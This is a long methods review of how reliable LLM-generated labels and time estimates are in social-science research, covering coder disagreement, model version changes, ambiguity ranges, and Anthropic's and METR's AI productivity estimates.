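In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) used questions with known answers, so they didn't need human labels. They had 20 models, released between August 2025 and May 2026, judge whether 100 peer reviews were AI-written. The reviews dated from 2020, before the release of public chatbots, so presumably none were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged none when it read one review at a time, whatever the prompt, but 11 to 13 when it read them in batches of ten. The five newest models never flagged more than two.

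They also gave the models food diaries for two arbitrary days and asked on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. The answer should have been the later day about half the time. They counted a result of 53% or more as a successful hack, and found that 73% of these hacks failed when they reused the specification with the next model released. They present this as support for a safeguard in which researchers commit to a method before the model they will run it on exists. But chance alone would produce almost the same failure rate. A coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 53 times in 31% of cases, so 69% of such results would fail to repeat. By their own calculation, a result must reach 59% to be significant, and only two of their 184 valid results on this task did.

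On these two questions, then, newer models gave a dishonest researcher little opportunity to manipulate the results. Their labels can still be misleading when the task depends more on judgement. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, used models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 to label about 2,900 tweets by American legislators as civil or uncivil, then estimated the difference between the parties. According to the human labels, Republicans' tweets were uncivil less often than Democrats'. All ten combinations of model and prompt showed the opposite, eight of them significantly.

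A careful researcher who tried all ten models would have seen them all agree and trusted the result. But they agreed because they made the same mistakes. When at least one of a pair of models mislabelled a tweet, both did so 52% of the time on average, compared with 13% if their errors had been unrelated. On two other datasets, of newspaper articles and campaign advertisements, the best models gave about the same estimate as the human labels.

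Design-based supervised learning brought every estimate for the tweets close to the human one, but the corrected estimates were imprecise. With 10% of the tweets labelled by hand, the 95% interval for the party gap was 25 points wide using the hand labels alone, 30 after correcting the best of the ten specifications, and 46 after correcting the worst. A weighted combination of three open models did about as well as the hand labels alone, so the language models added nothing on this task.

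Other recent results show that errors still differ between models. Yin and colleagues had three leading models score job tasks for exposure to AI and found agreement as low as 57%. A 2026 paper listed by MCML, a machine learning centre in Munich, found that labels from GPT-5.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model beat classifiers trained on human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. But only GPT-5.2 had the same balance of missed cases and false flags as people did. The other variants flagged too many texts about border control and economic competition.

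Some findings hold up under many specifications. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reanalysed a published text study with a range of methods and found that a much simpler classifier could probably have reached the same conclusion. However, the reanalysis didn't vary the prompts systematically.

### Models that change or disappear

Even a researcher who publishes the model's name, the prompt and the settings may not be able to get the same labels again, because companies replace their models quickly. Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *No Big Deal*, counted four new versions of ChatGPT between July 2024 and March 2025. In the period that Thomas and colleagues studied, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI together released a new general-purpose model every 14.5 days on average.

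A model can also change while its name stays the same. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that OpenAI silently updates models whose names end in "latest". They cite a test in which Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeated the same labelling tasks with the same models over several months. The labels varied enough to affect estimates and their statistical significance. Only a Llama model installed on the researchers' own computers varied less than human crowd workers.

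Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the comparison set several models against a single pool of workers, and that several separately recruited pools might have varied more. They would count a replication as successful if its results fall within a range researchers set in advance. This standard is easy to meet under stable conditions. For example, three runs of Gemma 4 on political advertisements gave F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. These scores also show that a model can be highly repeatable and still get a large share of the labels wrong.

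Updates that improve a model on average still change many individual answers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared old and new versions of five small open models on 3,000 exam questions. From Qwen 2 to Qwen 2.5, accuracy rose by 8 percentage points, but the new version got wrong 27% of the questions the old one had answered correctly. Across the five pairs, that share ranged from 25% to 29%. The old versions answered less than half of the questions correctly, so some of their right answers were probably lucky guesses, and labels on an easier task would change less. But a researcher who switches versions halfway through a corpus could create a false difference between the early and late texts, even if the new version is better.

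Model retirement is a harder problem because nobody outside the company can run the model again. Cheng and colleagues tested whether an open model, which anyone can store, could replace a commercial one. They used a statistical test of equivalence on seven management research tasks and found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, could replace GPT-4o on most of them. After a model is retired, researchers can run this test on a new task only if someone kept the model's labels.

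## Fourteen studies in which the human coders disagreed

Baumann and colleagues counted a model's conclusion as wrong when it differed from the one that human labels gave. That makes sense only if each text has a correct label and the human coders found it. Nakamura and colleagues gave people and models the same written instructions and treated neither's labels as the correct ones. They could then see how often people disagreed with each other before faulting a model for disagreeing with people.

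Three researchers, all PhD students, took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a speech at the United Nations treats climate change as a security threat. For each question, they drew 100 texts at random and labelled them separately, without discussing hard cases. Thirteen language models labelled the same texts, the oldest from May 2024 and the newest, GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The researchers also recruited 165 online crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts.

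The table shows how well the three authors agreed on eight of the questions. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures for agreement between pairs of coders.

| Question: does the text contain or concern… | Krippendorff's alpha | Texts on which all three agreed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 98 |
| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 82 |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.46 | 77 |
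| Climate change as a security threat | 0.43 | 81 |
| Gun control | 0.41 | 58 |
| An adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 46 |
| Enforcement of smoking bans | 0.22 | 55 |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 30 |

The three authors who coded British parliamentary speeches for emotive rhetoric agreed no more often than chance would predict. Three people answering at random, but saying "yes" as often as these three did, would have been unanimous on about 32 texts. In one of the disputed texts, a minister tells the House that a colleague's constituents should be proud of her campaign for their local hospital. That could be emotive rhetoric or ordinary parliamentary courtesy, and the codebook evidently didn't settle which.

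### Models split on the same texts as people

Recent models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. On the seven questions where the authors agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61 with each other, and the models averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with them, leaving out Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest model. On the other seven questions, the authors averaged 0.28 with each other, and the models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other if its labels are less erratic than theirs. The crowd workers did worse than the models, matching the authors' labels 65% of the time.

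The models also disagreed more on the texts that divided people. When the three authors were unanimous, disagreement among the 13 models was equivalent to less than one dissenting model. When the authors split, it was equivalent to about two. Most of the models tested with 64 versions of the prompt also changed their labels more often on the texts that people disagreed about.

The study's authors did the human coding themselves, so they knew what they were testing, and they had none of the training that coding teams usually get. Each sample was small. The authors also wrote the codebooks from the published articles with GPT-5.5's help, which may have made the rules easier for models to follow. They partly addressed this concern by repeating the comparison on three other studies with codebooks written by experts. On a task about nostalgia in political texts, the original coders' alpha with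 each other was 0.56, and GPT-5.5's with them was 0.54.

However, a model can agree with a person as often as another person does and still produce a different total. Suppose two people code 100 interviews as "yes" or "no" and differ on ten, five in each direction. Their percentages of "yes" answers are identical. A model also differs from the first person on ten interviews, but answers "yes" on all ten. It agrees with the first person on 90% of interviews, as the second person does, but its percentage of "yes" answers is 10 points higher. Nakamura and colleagues' agreement rates therefore can't show that a model's percentage is as good as a person's.

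### What a clearer codebook changed

The researchers then rewrote the codebook for one of the worst questions, which asked whether a passage from American foreign policy discussions concerned an adversary's domestic politics. They added clearer definitions, rules for what to include and leave out, and guidance on mixed passages. Alpha among the researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the researchers, but two small models from 2024 did worse than before, perhaps because the longer rules were too much for them.

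Some of the improvement may come from familiarity, since the same three people wrote the new rules and relabelled the same 100 texts. The crowd workers are a cleaner test because each saw only one version of the codebook. Those given the new version disagreed with each other much less, but their agreement with the authors rose by only about 5 points, which could be chance.

Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, revised codebook rules and tested them on texts they had not used for the revision. They used two published codebooks, one for political violence in Pakistan and one for how politicians take credit or shift blame after European summits. When a model disagreed with the human label, they read the text against the codebook. If the rules clearly supported the human label, they counted it as a model error. If the rules supported the model, or similar texts had different human labels,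 they attributed the disagreement to the labels. If a rule was vague or contradictory, they treated the codebook as defective. In the remaining cases, resolving the disagreement would have required a new decision about the concept itself, so they left the codebook unchanged. Revising only the defective rules reduced the targeted errors for both codebooks.

The summit codebook also shows how much trained coders can know beyond the written rules. The original team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and discussion, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The lack of training in Nakamura and colleagues' study therefore probably did lower the coders' agreement. But if a team agrees because of conventions it never wrote down, neither other coders nor a model can reproduce its figure from the written codebook.

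### A range instead of a percentage

Some texts will stay ambiguous under any codebook. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting the range that covers every defensible reading of them. For a share, the ends of the range are

lowest share = clear positives / all texts

highest share = (clear positives + ambiguous texts) / all texts

If 30 of 100 texts are clearly positive, 56 are clearly negative and 14 could fairly be read either way, the positive share is between 30% and 44%. A majority vote of three coders might give 36%, but that would only reflect how those three people happened to read the ambiguous texts. The midpoint, 37%, is no better, because there is no reason to think that half of the ambiguous texts should count as positive.

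The range doesn't include sampling error. If the 100 texts are a random sample from a larger corpus, adding the usual margins of error widens it to roughly 21% to 54%. With 10,000 texts in the same proportions, it would be 29% to 45%, and nearly all of that width would come from ambiguity.

A researcher can estimate the share of ambiguous texts without reading all 10,000. Several models label every text, and the researcher marks the texts on which they disagree, then reads a random sample to check how well disagreement identifies ambiguity. Suppose the models disagree on 10% of the texts. In a sample of 500, they disagree on 50, but a careful reader finds 70 ambiguous. The corrected share is 10% + (70 − 50)/500, or 14%, which is the width of the range. Economists apply the same correction to labels.

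The reader should count a text as ambiguous whenever a defensible alternative reading remains, because marking too few texts makes the range falsely narrow, while marking too many only widens it. If every split among the three authors counted as ambiguity, the range would be 2 points wide for negative campaigning and 70 points wide for emotive rhetoric. A 70-point range is almost useless for describing the speeches, but it shows that the researcher should not publish a percentage.

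Estimated differences between groups are even more sensitive to ambiguous passages. Nakamura and colleagues reanalysed a study of which countries describe climate change as a security threat at the United Nations. They judged 24 of 200 randomly chosen speech passages ambiguous, including one that called global warming a "grave threat to humankind's survival" without mentioning the Security Council. Ordinary regressions on the model's labels gave fairly narrow intervals, with or without a correction from human labels. But the ambiguous passages alone could reverse the sign of a coefficient.

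Suppose one group of countries is 5 points ahead of another on the clear texts, and 12% of the texts in each group are ambiguous. Reading all the ambiguous texts as positive in one group and negative in the other moves the gap by 12 points, so it could be anywhere from −7 to 17. That range is probably too wide, because it allows a coder to count "grave threat" as security language when a small island says it but not when France does. A coder who applied either reading to everyone would move both groups' shares together, and if such phrases were equally common in both, the gap would stay at 5. A researcher can therefore learn more by recomputing the gap under each consistent reading than by reporting only the extremes.

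### Whether human labels are the standard

Ludwig and colleagues want human labels to anchor every estimate, and their correction requires a right answer. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) supports this approach by explicitly assuming that each text has one correct label once the codebook is fully specified. It sets aside subjective and truly ambiguous tasks. On this view, the authors' failure to agree about emotive rhetoric shows that their codebook was unfinished. The rewritten codebook gives this view some support, since better rules removed much of the disagreement, but a lot remained, with an alpha of 0.64.

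Other researchers treat human labels as one noisy measurement among several. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* considers television advertisements, where two people rarely agree fully on whether an ad tells a story. Suppose that ads with stories really raise sales by 10%, and that the human ratings have a reliability of 0.6 (60% of their variation reflects the ads and the rest is noise). A regression on those ratings finds an effect of about 6%. Correcting a model's estimate with the same ratings also moves it toward 6%, and adding more ratings only narrows the margin of error around 6%.

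The proposed remedy is to have a second person rate the ads independently. Noise that affects only one rater can't make their ratings agree, so their agreement helps to recover the 10%. This fails if both raters share a misunderstanding.

Hardy, in *All that Glitters*, found that expert ratings of classroom teaching had very low reliability. Some models looked better than human raters on standard measures, but after accounting for the unreliable labels, Hardy found serious flaws in those models, including racial biases.

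*What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art* (Bisbee and Spirling, 2025) still required a "gold standard" sample, but allowed the most advanced language model available to produce it instead of people. The title of their next working paper, first drafted in June 2025, begins *What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard*. *AI and Research Methods*, a survey of the field, likewise calls human-coded standards "less secure" now that models match or beat people on some tasks.

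*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether people's labels deserve priority. Three trained people and five models coded 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI assistant, using a codebook with 72 codes. The models did badly by the usual measure, overlap with people's codes. Two people's codes for a message overlapped by 0.52 on average, where 1 means identical, and a person's and a model's by only 0.30. An education researcher then compared human and model code sets in pairs, without knowing which was which. Among the 515 pairs where the researcher preferred one set, they chose the human set 51.5% of the time (95% interval 47% to 56%).

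That near-tie is an average over very different models. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders 59% of the time and GPT-4o only 40% of the time, so another mix of models would have changed the result. The result also depends on one expert, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another might have sided with the human coders. Still, the comparison shows that low agreement with people isn't proof of bad coding.

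For some concepts, researchers want to know how people differ, so neither a single human standard nor a range of defensible readings fits. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, estimate a separate average for each group of readers. In their data, men rated online comments as slightly more offensive than women did (1.77 against 1.58 on a scale from 1 to 5), and the differences between age groups were larger. Intervals based on GPT-5.2's uncorrected ratings contained the age groups' actual averages only 12% of the time. Adding a small number of human ratings raised that to 95%. On this view, offensiveness has a true value for each audience, and a single average hides the differences. This approach suits questions about how readers react, but it wouldn't help determine whether a speech meets a written definition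 of a security threat, because the researcher has to decide what the definition means.

### Validation without human labels

In *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen (2026) proposes a way to check labels without human coders, who may be unreliable. The model reads a passage and labels it, say, "negative". It then writes 100 new passages of the same kind that are meant to be negative, and software measures how similar they are to the original. The label passes if the original resembles them about as closely as another passage written from the same label would.

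Two conditions have to hold first. When the model labels passages it wrote itself, it must return the intended label at least 90% of the time. Passages written from different labels must also differ clearly, because otherwise any label would pass.

The first condition is a useful test of false precision. Claude 4.5 Sonnet could reliably write and recognise positive, neutral and negative passages. Hansen then added "mostly positive" and "mostly negative" to the scale. Claude wrote passages like a news article it had rated "mostly negative", but when it read them back, it gave only 7% of them that label. For passages like a Reddit comment, the figure was 5%. The model couldn't use the extra steps consistently, so the five-step scale looked more exact than it was.

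Hansen also tried the method on sentences from financial news that people had already labelled. Where the annotators had all agreed, 82% of Claude's labels passed, and 92% matched the human label. Where they had agreed less, 68% passed and 65% matched. Some passing labels contradicted the human ones. For example, Claude called some sentences good news for a share price when people had marked them neutral, and Hansen thinks Claude was often right.

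The weakness is that the model checks itself. Hansen recognises that the model could mislabel passages and also write the wrong kind of passage for each label, so that the two mistakes cancel out, but considers this highly unlikely. A partial misunderstanding seems much more likely. Alibaba's model didn't count import tariffs as a political risk when it scored Best Buy's earnings call. A model with the same misunderstanding could write calls about tariffs as examples of "no political risk", label them that way, and pass the check. The method can catch a label that a model uses inconsistently, but somebody still has to read the texts to catch a concept that it consistently gets wrong.

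### Ambiguous texts or shared mistakes

When the texts that divide human coders also divide models, Nakamura and colleagues take this as a sign that the texts are ambiguous. But a text could also divide coders because it is difficult. A long passage with a rule buried in its last sentence has a right answer, but tired readers and weak models will sometimes miss it.

Experts should do better than other coders on difficult texts but not on ambiguous ones. Nakamura and colleagues recruited five political scientists who specialise in the subjects of two of the studies, and each labelled 20 texts. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts where the models disagreed least, but only 60% of the time on those where the models disagreed most. The three authors also agreed 60% of the time on those texts, which suggests that the texts were ambiguous rather than difficult, although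 each figure covers only 20 texts.

Agreement is harder to interpret, because coders who agree may share a mistake. On the texts where the models disagreed least, they agreed with each other 99% of the time but with the experts only 90% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' data, when all five models gave a message the same code, a human coder had given it that code only 63% of the time.

Liu and colleagues believe that people share mistakes too. For a code about reading and writing skills, the blind expert endorsed 61% of the disputed uses by models and 30% of those by people, which they attribute to people's shared habit of applying the code too narrowly. Their evidence for this is thin. The human coders' overlap on that code was only 0.48, and each comparison set one person's codes against one model's, so it doesn't show that several people had agreed on the messages where the expert overruled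 them. For some other codes, the expert endorsed more of the human uses. For one about adapting tasks to pupils of different levels, the figures were 86% for people and 27% for models.

The range for ambiguous texts doesn't account for mistakes that everyone shares. In the example with 100 texts, suppose ten of the 56 "clear" negatives are positives that everyone missed. The correct range is then 40% to 54%, not 30% to 44%. In Nakamura and colleagues' fuller method, human readers can correct a model's errors on clear texts, but the method can't correct the readers' own errors.

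### The objection to counting at all

Some interpretive researchers would say that a range makes the same mistake as a percentage. Krippendorff, whose alpha measures agreement, held that texts have no "reader-independent" qualities, because readers bring the meaning to the words. If that is so, a label records one coder's reading of an interview, and a total of such labels isn't a property of the interviews. The worry that mechanical counting loses the concept goes back at least to the critic Siegfried Kracauer, whose 1952 work Nakamura and colleagues cite. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* makes a milder version of the argument about psychological concepts. It treats disagreement as part of the measurement and considers perfect agreement unrealistic even for trained people.

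The objection is right about the nurse who could no longer manage nights once her mother fell ill. Her shifts and her mother's illness each mattered because of the other, so they aren't rival explanations. Making a coder choose between them discards that connection, which is the most useful thing she said, and marking her interview as ambiguous records only that the choice was hard. A hospital that wanted to keep nurses like her would learn more from reading ten such interviews than from any estimate of how many there were.

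Nakamura and colleagues answer that researchers can narrow the defensible readings with better rules and measure what remains. A simpler reply is that a researcher who writes that "most" of the nurses left because of their shifts, or that the complaint was "common", has already made a claim about numbers, without saying how many interviews it covers or what counted as a complaint. Declining to count doesn't remove that claim and makes it harder to check. The objection is strongest when a study explains how people's reasons fit together but doesn't claim how many people share them, because a percentage would add nothing.

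## Hours saved by AI, as estimated by AI

A chat transcript shows what somebody did with AI, but nobody did the same work without it, so a model asked how many hours the AI saved has to guess how long the work would have taken otherwise. Rereading the text, as coders can do when they disagree about an interview, doesn't help because the transcript never contained that figure.

Anthropic and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, have both used a model to estimate how much time AI saves. The model reads a transcript and estimates how long a skilled person would have needed without AI, and researchers compare that with the time the user spent with AI. Anthropic's headline result was a single figure for the whole American economy, 1.8% a year of extra productivity growth. METR estimated that seven of its own staff worked 1.5 to 13 times faster with AI, and called this range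 a soft upper bound.

### From 100,000 conversations to 1.8%

In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) used 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the chat service of their employer, Anthropic. For each one, Claude estimated how many hours "a competent professional" with the right skills, context and tools would have needed. In response to a second prompt, Claude estimated how many minutes the user had spent, based on the number of messages and realistic typing and reading speeds. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude cut the time by about 80%.

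To extend these estimates to the whole economy, they matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, an American government database of the tasks in each occupation. They used the median estimate for each task, partly because Claude sometimes produced implausible ones, such as programming jobs that would take a person years. They weighted each task by its share of the occupation's working time and by the occupation's share of American wages.

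| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Which O*NET task a conversation matches | Claude |
| Hours the task would take without AI | Claude |
| Minutes the user spent with AI | Claude |
| Share of working time that each task takes | Claude |
| Each occupation's share of total wages | Government statistics |
| Gain on tasks missing from the sample | Assumed to be zero |
| Time until everyone uses AI for these tasks | Assumed to be ten years |

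Only the wage figures come from measurement. Claude estimated the shares of working time from each occupation's title and list of tasks, and was told not to worry whether the hours added up to 40. It estimated, for example, that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analysing and rewriting programs. Readers can easily overlook these estimates because they look like government statistics.

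The formula that combines these inputs is roughly

annual gain = (1/10) × Σ (share of wages × share of working time × ln(time without AI / time with AI))

The logarithm comes from Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics for adding up small productivity gains. An 80% time saving means the work takes a fifth as long, a fivefold speed-up, and ln 5 is about 1.61. A gain of 1.8% a year adds up to about 18% over ten years. If every covered task sped up fivefold, those tasks would make up about 11% of paid work (0.18/1.61).

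The text gives the result to one decimal place, but a chart caption converts it into a 1.08% annual rise in total factor productivity, the part of growth that doesn't come from adding labour or equipment. The second decimal place comes only from multiplying the result, 1.8, by 0.6, labour's approximate share of income.

### What Anthropic tested

Tamkin and McCrory first checked whether the estimates depended on the prompt's wording. One version asked about "an employee with appropriate skills" and another about a skilled professional, with 1,800 conversations for each. The logarithms of the estimates correlated at 0.89 to 0.93. As with GABRIEL's ratings, such a correlation can't show that the estimates are the right size.

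In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the time for 1,000 open-source software tasks from their titles and descriptions. The developers had recorded how long they expected each task to take and then how long it actually took.

| Estimate | Rank correlation with tracked time | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude, after ten worked examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

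Tamkin and McCrory describe Claude as only slightly worse than the developers, which is fair for the rank correlation. The gap is wider for the correlation with the logarithm of the tracked time, which is closer to what the formula uses. Based on the squared correlations, the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in that logarithm and Claude's for about 21%. The task was harder for Claude, because the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar tasks took.

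Claude overestimated how long short tasks take, underestimated long ones, and tended to guess too high overall. If the tasks in ordinary chats are mostly short, the estimated savings are too large. Tamkin and McCrory say only that true task lengths "may be slightly shorter" than they report.

The test differed from the main study in ways that could matter. Claude saw a short description instead of a finished conversation, and it was asked to answer with only a number, whereas in the main study it was asked to give a few sentences of reasoning first. All the test's tasks were in software development. No test checked Claude's estimates of the time spent with AI, or of how people divide their working week, against any record. Tamkin and McCrory list their lack of real-world data to validate the time estimates as a limitation.

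### How an error carries through

If Claude's estimates are all wrong by the same factor, the effect on the 1.8% is easy to work out. Suppose every covered task takes 18 minutes with AI and Claude estimates 90 minutes without it.

| True time without AI | Time saved | Speed-up | Annual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 40% | 1.7 times | 0.6% |
| 45 minutes | 60% | 2.5 times | 1.0% |
| 90 minutes (Claude's estimate) | 80% | 5 times | 1.8% |
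| 180 minutes | 90% | 10 times | 2.6% |
| 270 minutes | 93% | 15 times | 3.0% |

Because of the logarithm, halving the time without AI cuts the result by 43% instead of 50%. But the published decimal place implies that 1.8 differs from 1.7, and a factor-of-two error in that time changes the result by 0.8.

Doubling the time spent with AI has the same effect on the estimated speed-up as halving the time without it, because the estimate depends only on their ratio. Tamkin and McCrory warn that they couldn't see the work people do after closing the chat, such as checking and correcting the answer. In their most extreme example, Claude estimated that a curriculum task took users 11 minutes instead of 4.5 hours, a 25-fold speed-up. If a teacher then spent an hour fitting the material to the class, the time saved would fall from 96% to 74%, and the speed-up to less than fourfold.

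Random errors would largely cancel across thousands of tasks, but Claude tended to overestimate in the software test. An error in the shares of working time changes the result in proportion. If the covered tasks take up a fifth less of people's time than Claude estimates, the 1.8% falls by a fifth, to about 1.4%.

Randomised trials, in which chance decides who uses AI, have typically found smaller savings. Tamkin and McCrory list savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, as well as a loss of time. They suggest that the trials may have found less because they included the work of finishing the job or tested older models. Savings of 40% on every covered task would put the annual gain at 0.6%, as in the first row of the table.

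### The January 2026 revision

In January, Anthropic (2026) repeated the calculation in its Economic Index report with ten times as many conversations and got 1.8 percentage points again. The report then multiplied the gain on each task by Claude's success rate, since Claude doesn't always succeed. The estimate fell to 1.2 points for conversations on Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

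Claude also estimated the success rates, which average 67% on Claude.ai and 49% on the API. Anthropic's researchers compared the classifiers with human judgement on a small set of transcripts, along with internal and synthetic data for the API, and describe the measures as directionally accurate. The correction is an improvement, but it adds another of Claude's estimates to the calculation.

Multiplying the gain by 67% is also only one of several possible corrections, as acknowledged in a footnote. It suits a task made of many small parts, where a person uses Claude only for the parts it can do. Suppose instead that Claude either finishes the whole task or fails, and the person then does all the work by hand. The 90-minute task then takes 18 minutes plus a 33% chance of another 90, or about 48 minutes on average. The saving drops to 47%, and the annual gain to about 0.7 points.

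Anthropic also varied how easily workers can shift their time from one task to another. A teacher who plans lessons faster doesn't get through a class faster, so tasks that AI can't speed up may limit how much the whole job speeds up.

| Assumption | Gain in percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 |
| Adjusted for success | 1.2 (Claude.ai), 1.0 (API) |
| Slow tasks hold back the rest | 0.7 to 0.9 |
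| Slow tasks hold back the rest, adjusted for success | 0.8 (Claude.ai), 0.6 (API) |
| Workers shift easily to the faster tasks | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Original method, but counting rare tasks | about 5 |

The last figure appears only in a footnote. In the first study, a privacy rule removed any task that appeared fewer than 15 times in the 100,000 conversations, so those tasks counted as having no gain. In a sample of a million conversations, many more tasks pass the rule, and including all of them would make the estimate roughly 5 points. Anthropic instead counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations, and says it chose this cut-off because it replicates the earlier result.

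That choice is defensible, because 15 in 100,000 is close to 200 in a million, and 15 conversations are a weak basis for claiming that a whole occupation has sped up. But it means that the second 1.8 does not independently confirm the first, and that a threshold meant to protect users' privacy affected the original headline figure as much as any of Claude's time estimates did. At the same fivefold speed-up, 5 points would require the covered tasks to make up about 31% of paid work instead of 11%.

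The time estimates also changed. In November, the estimate for the average task on Claude.ai was about 90 minutes without AI. In the January report, it was 3.1 hours without AI and 15 minutes with it, which would be a twelvefold speed-up. The two averages are calculated differently. The first is an average of medians, and outliers may well be inflating the second. Anyone who quotes either as the length of a typical task should say which it is.

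The later reports kept the method but did not publish a new national estimate in their main findings. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that the time people would need without AI had fallen by about two minutes since the previous report, a statistically significant change at the 5% level. Two minutes is about 1% of 3.1 hours. The model's estimates are often off by far more than that, and the significance test can't show that the model would detect a two-minute change in the work itself. In June, Anthropic (2026) added a survey of about 9,700 users, 86% of whom reported that AI had made them faster. The survey is a useful second source, but users gave their own impressions rather than measured times.

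### METR's seven employees

In February 2026, METR applied the method to 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. GPT-4o condensed each transcript, keeping the changes to the code, and GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to produce the successful output. In the prompt, METR instructed GPT-5 to count no time for failed or abandoned work, setting up the agents, or repairing trivial bugs the agent had introduced.

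METR calculated the time people spent with AI from records of their messages instead of asking a model to estimate it. It divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person had typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was working with several agents. This is a rough measure because it misses long stretches of reading and counts a one-line message as ten minutes, but its errors don't depend on a model's judgement.

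To check GPT-5's estimates, four people estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and a fifth did so for eight more from the finished work. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, with some larger misses, and most were higher. The logarithms of the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83. METR's post compares this with the 0.67 for developers in Anthropic's test, but the comparison is loose because the developers' estimates were checked against tracked time rather than other people's estimates.

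The seven people's factors ran from 2.11 to 11.62 as point estimates, and from about 1.5 to 13 once METR had allowed for variation from day to day. That range leaves out the error of GPT-5 itself. Here are four of the seven, with the factor each would have if GPT-5's estimates were two or three times too high:

| Staff member | METR's estimate | If twice too high | If three times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
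| A | 11.62 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| B | 6.34 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| D | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| G | 2.11 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Errors on single transcripts partly cancel over a month, so the last column is probably too pessimistic. But if the estimates were consistently too high by as much as METR saw, the person with the lowest factor would have saved almost no time. The post treats the method as good enough to tell a factor of 1 from 10 or 100, but the two decimals in its appendix imply much more precision than that.

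Even a correct factor can mislead, because an agent may do work that an engineer would otherwise have skipped. Staff member A, the person at the top, averaged 11.3 hours a day with Claude Code, often running several agents at once. Multiplying those hours by 11.62 gives more than 130 hours of engineering a day. In one session, A sent two messages and had the agent evaluate 23 software tools. GPT-5 estimated that this would take a person 785 minutes, but an engineer without an agent might have tried three of the tools and picked one.

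METR says the time-savings factor should be treated as an upper bound on the real gain, partly because people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have done. In the eight pieces of finished work that one employee assessed, about 47% of the estimated time went on things the employee wouldn't have done without AI. People also choose AI for the tasks it suits and spend the rest of the day on others. Someone who codes for four hours at four times the normal speed and spends another four in meetings gets 20 hours of work done in eight, a gain of 2.5 times rather than 4.

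Several staff members also estimated their own speed-up on a few working days. Every estimate was below GPT-5's, and most were below the bottom of its 90% interval.

### Checks against a clock

People's own estimates of the time AI saves them are a poor benchmark, as an earlier METR study showed. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes its abstract. In 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer, according to a summary by Dubach. GPT-5's estimates were even higher than the staff's own, so if the staff overrated their savings as these developers did, the transcript method may overstate the gain by more than the check on 34 estimates suggests.

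Estimates can also be too low. For *FrontierFinance* (2026), a set of test tasks for AI agents, a finance professional estimated that the tasks would take a person 12.5 hours on average, but analysts needed more than 18. Part of the difference came from the test's extra requirements, such as following a detailed marking scheme, but real jobs have extra requirements too.

Models also misjudge how long their own work takes. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) describes a test in which models predicted, before doing a task, how many seconds they would need. GPT-5's predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the measured times, about as high as the developers' rank correlation in Anthropic's test. But the typical prediction from the leading models was four to six times too long, because they gave durations that would suit a person.

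Newer trials haven't settled how much time AI tools save. METR's follow-up, published in the same month as its transcript study, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Dubach gives its estimates as 18% less time for developers who had taken part before and 4% less for new recruits, with both intervals including a slowdown. An 18% saving is a speed-up of 1.2 times, which is below the lowest figure in the transcript study.

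The two studies have opposite biases, though. Between 30% and 50% of the developers in the follow-up had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, presumably the ones where AI helps most, so the trial probably understates the gain. The transcripts contain only tasks people chose to do with AI, so they overstate it. It was also hard to time trial participants who ran several agents at once. METR (2026) is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, and its transcript post proposes running the method on the participants of a trial to see whether it predicts the measured result, which would be the first real test of the level of its estimates.

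Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has also used this method to estimate the effort behind pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Epoch notes that METR's check "does not transfer directly" to its figures, because its model read the code changes and not the transcripts. It also found that making the model think harder changed the median estimate by only 10.1% on 20 requests, so the estimate is at least fairly stable.

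### What a reader can take from each figure

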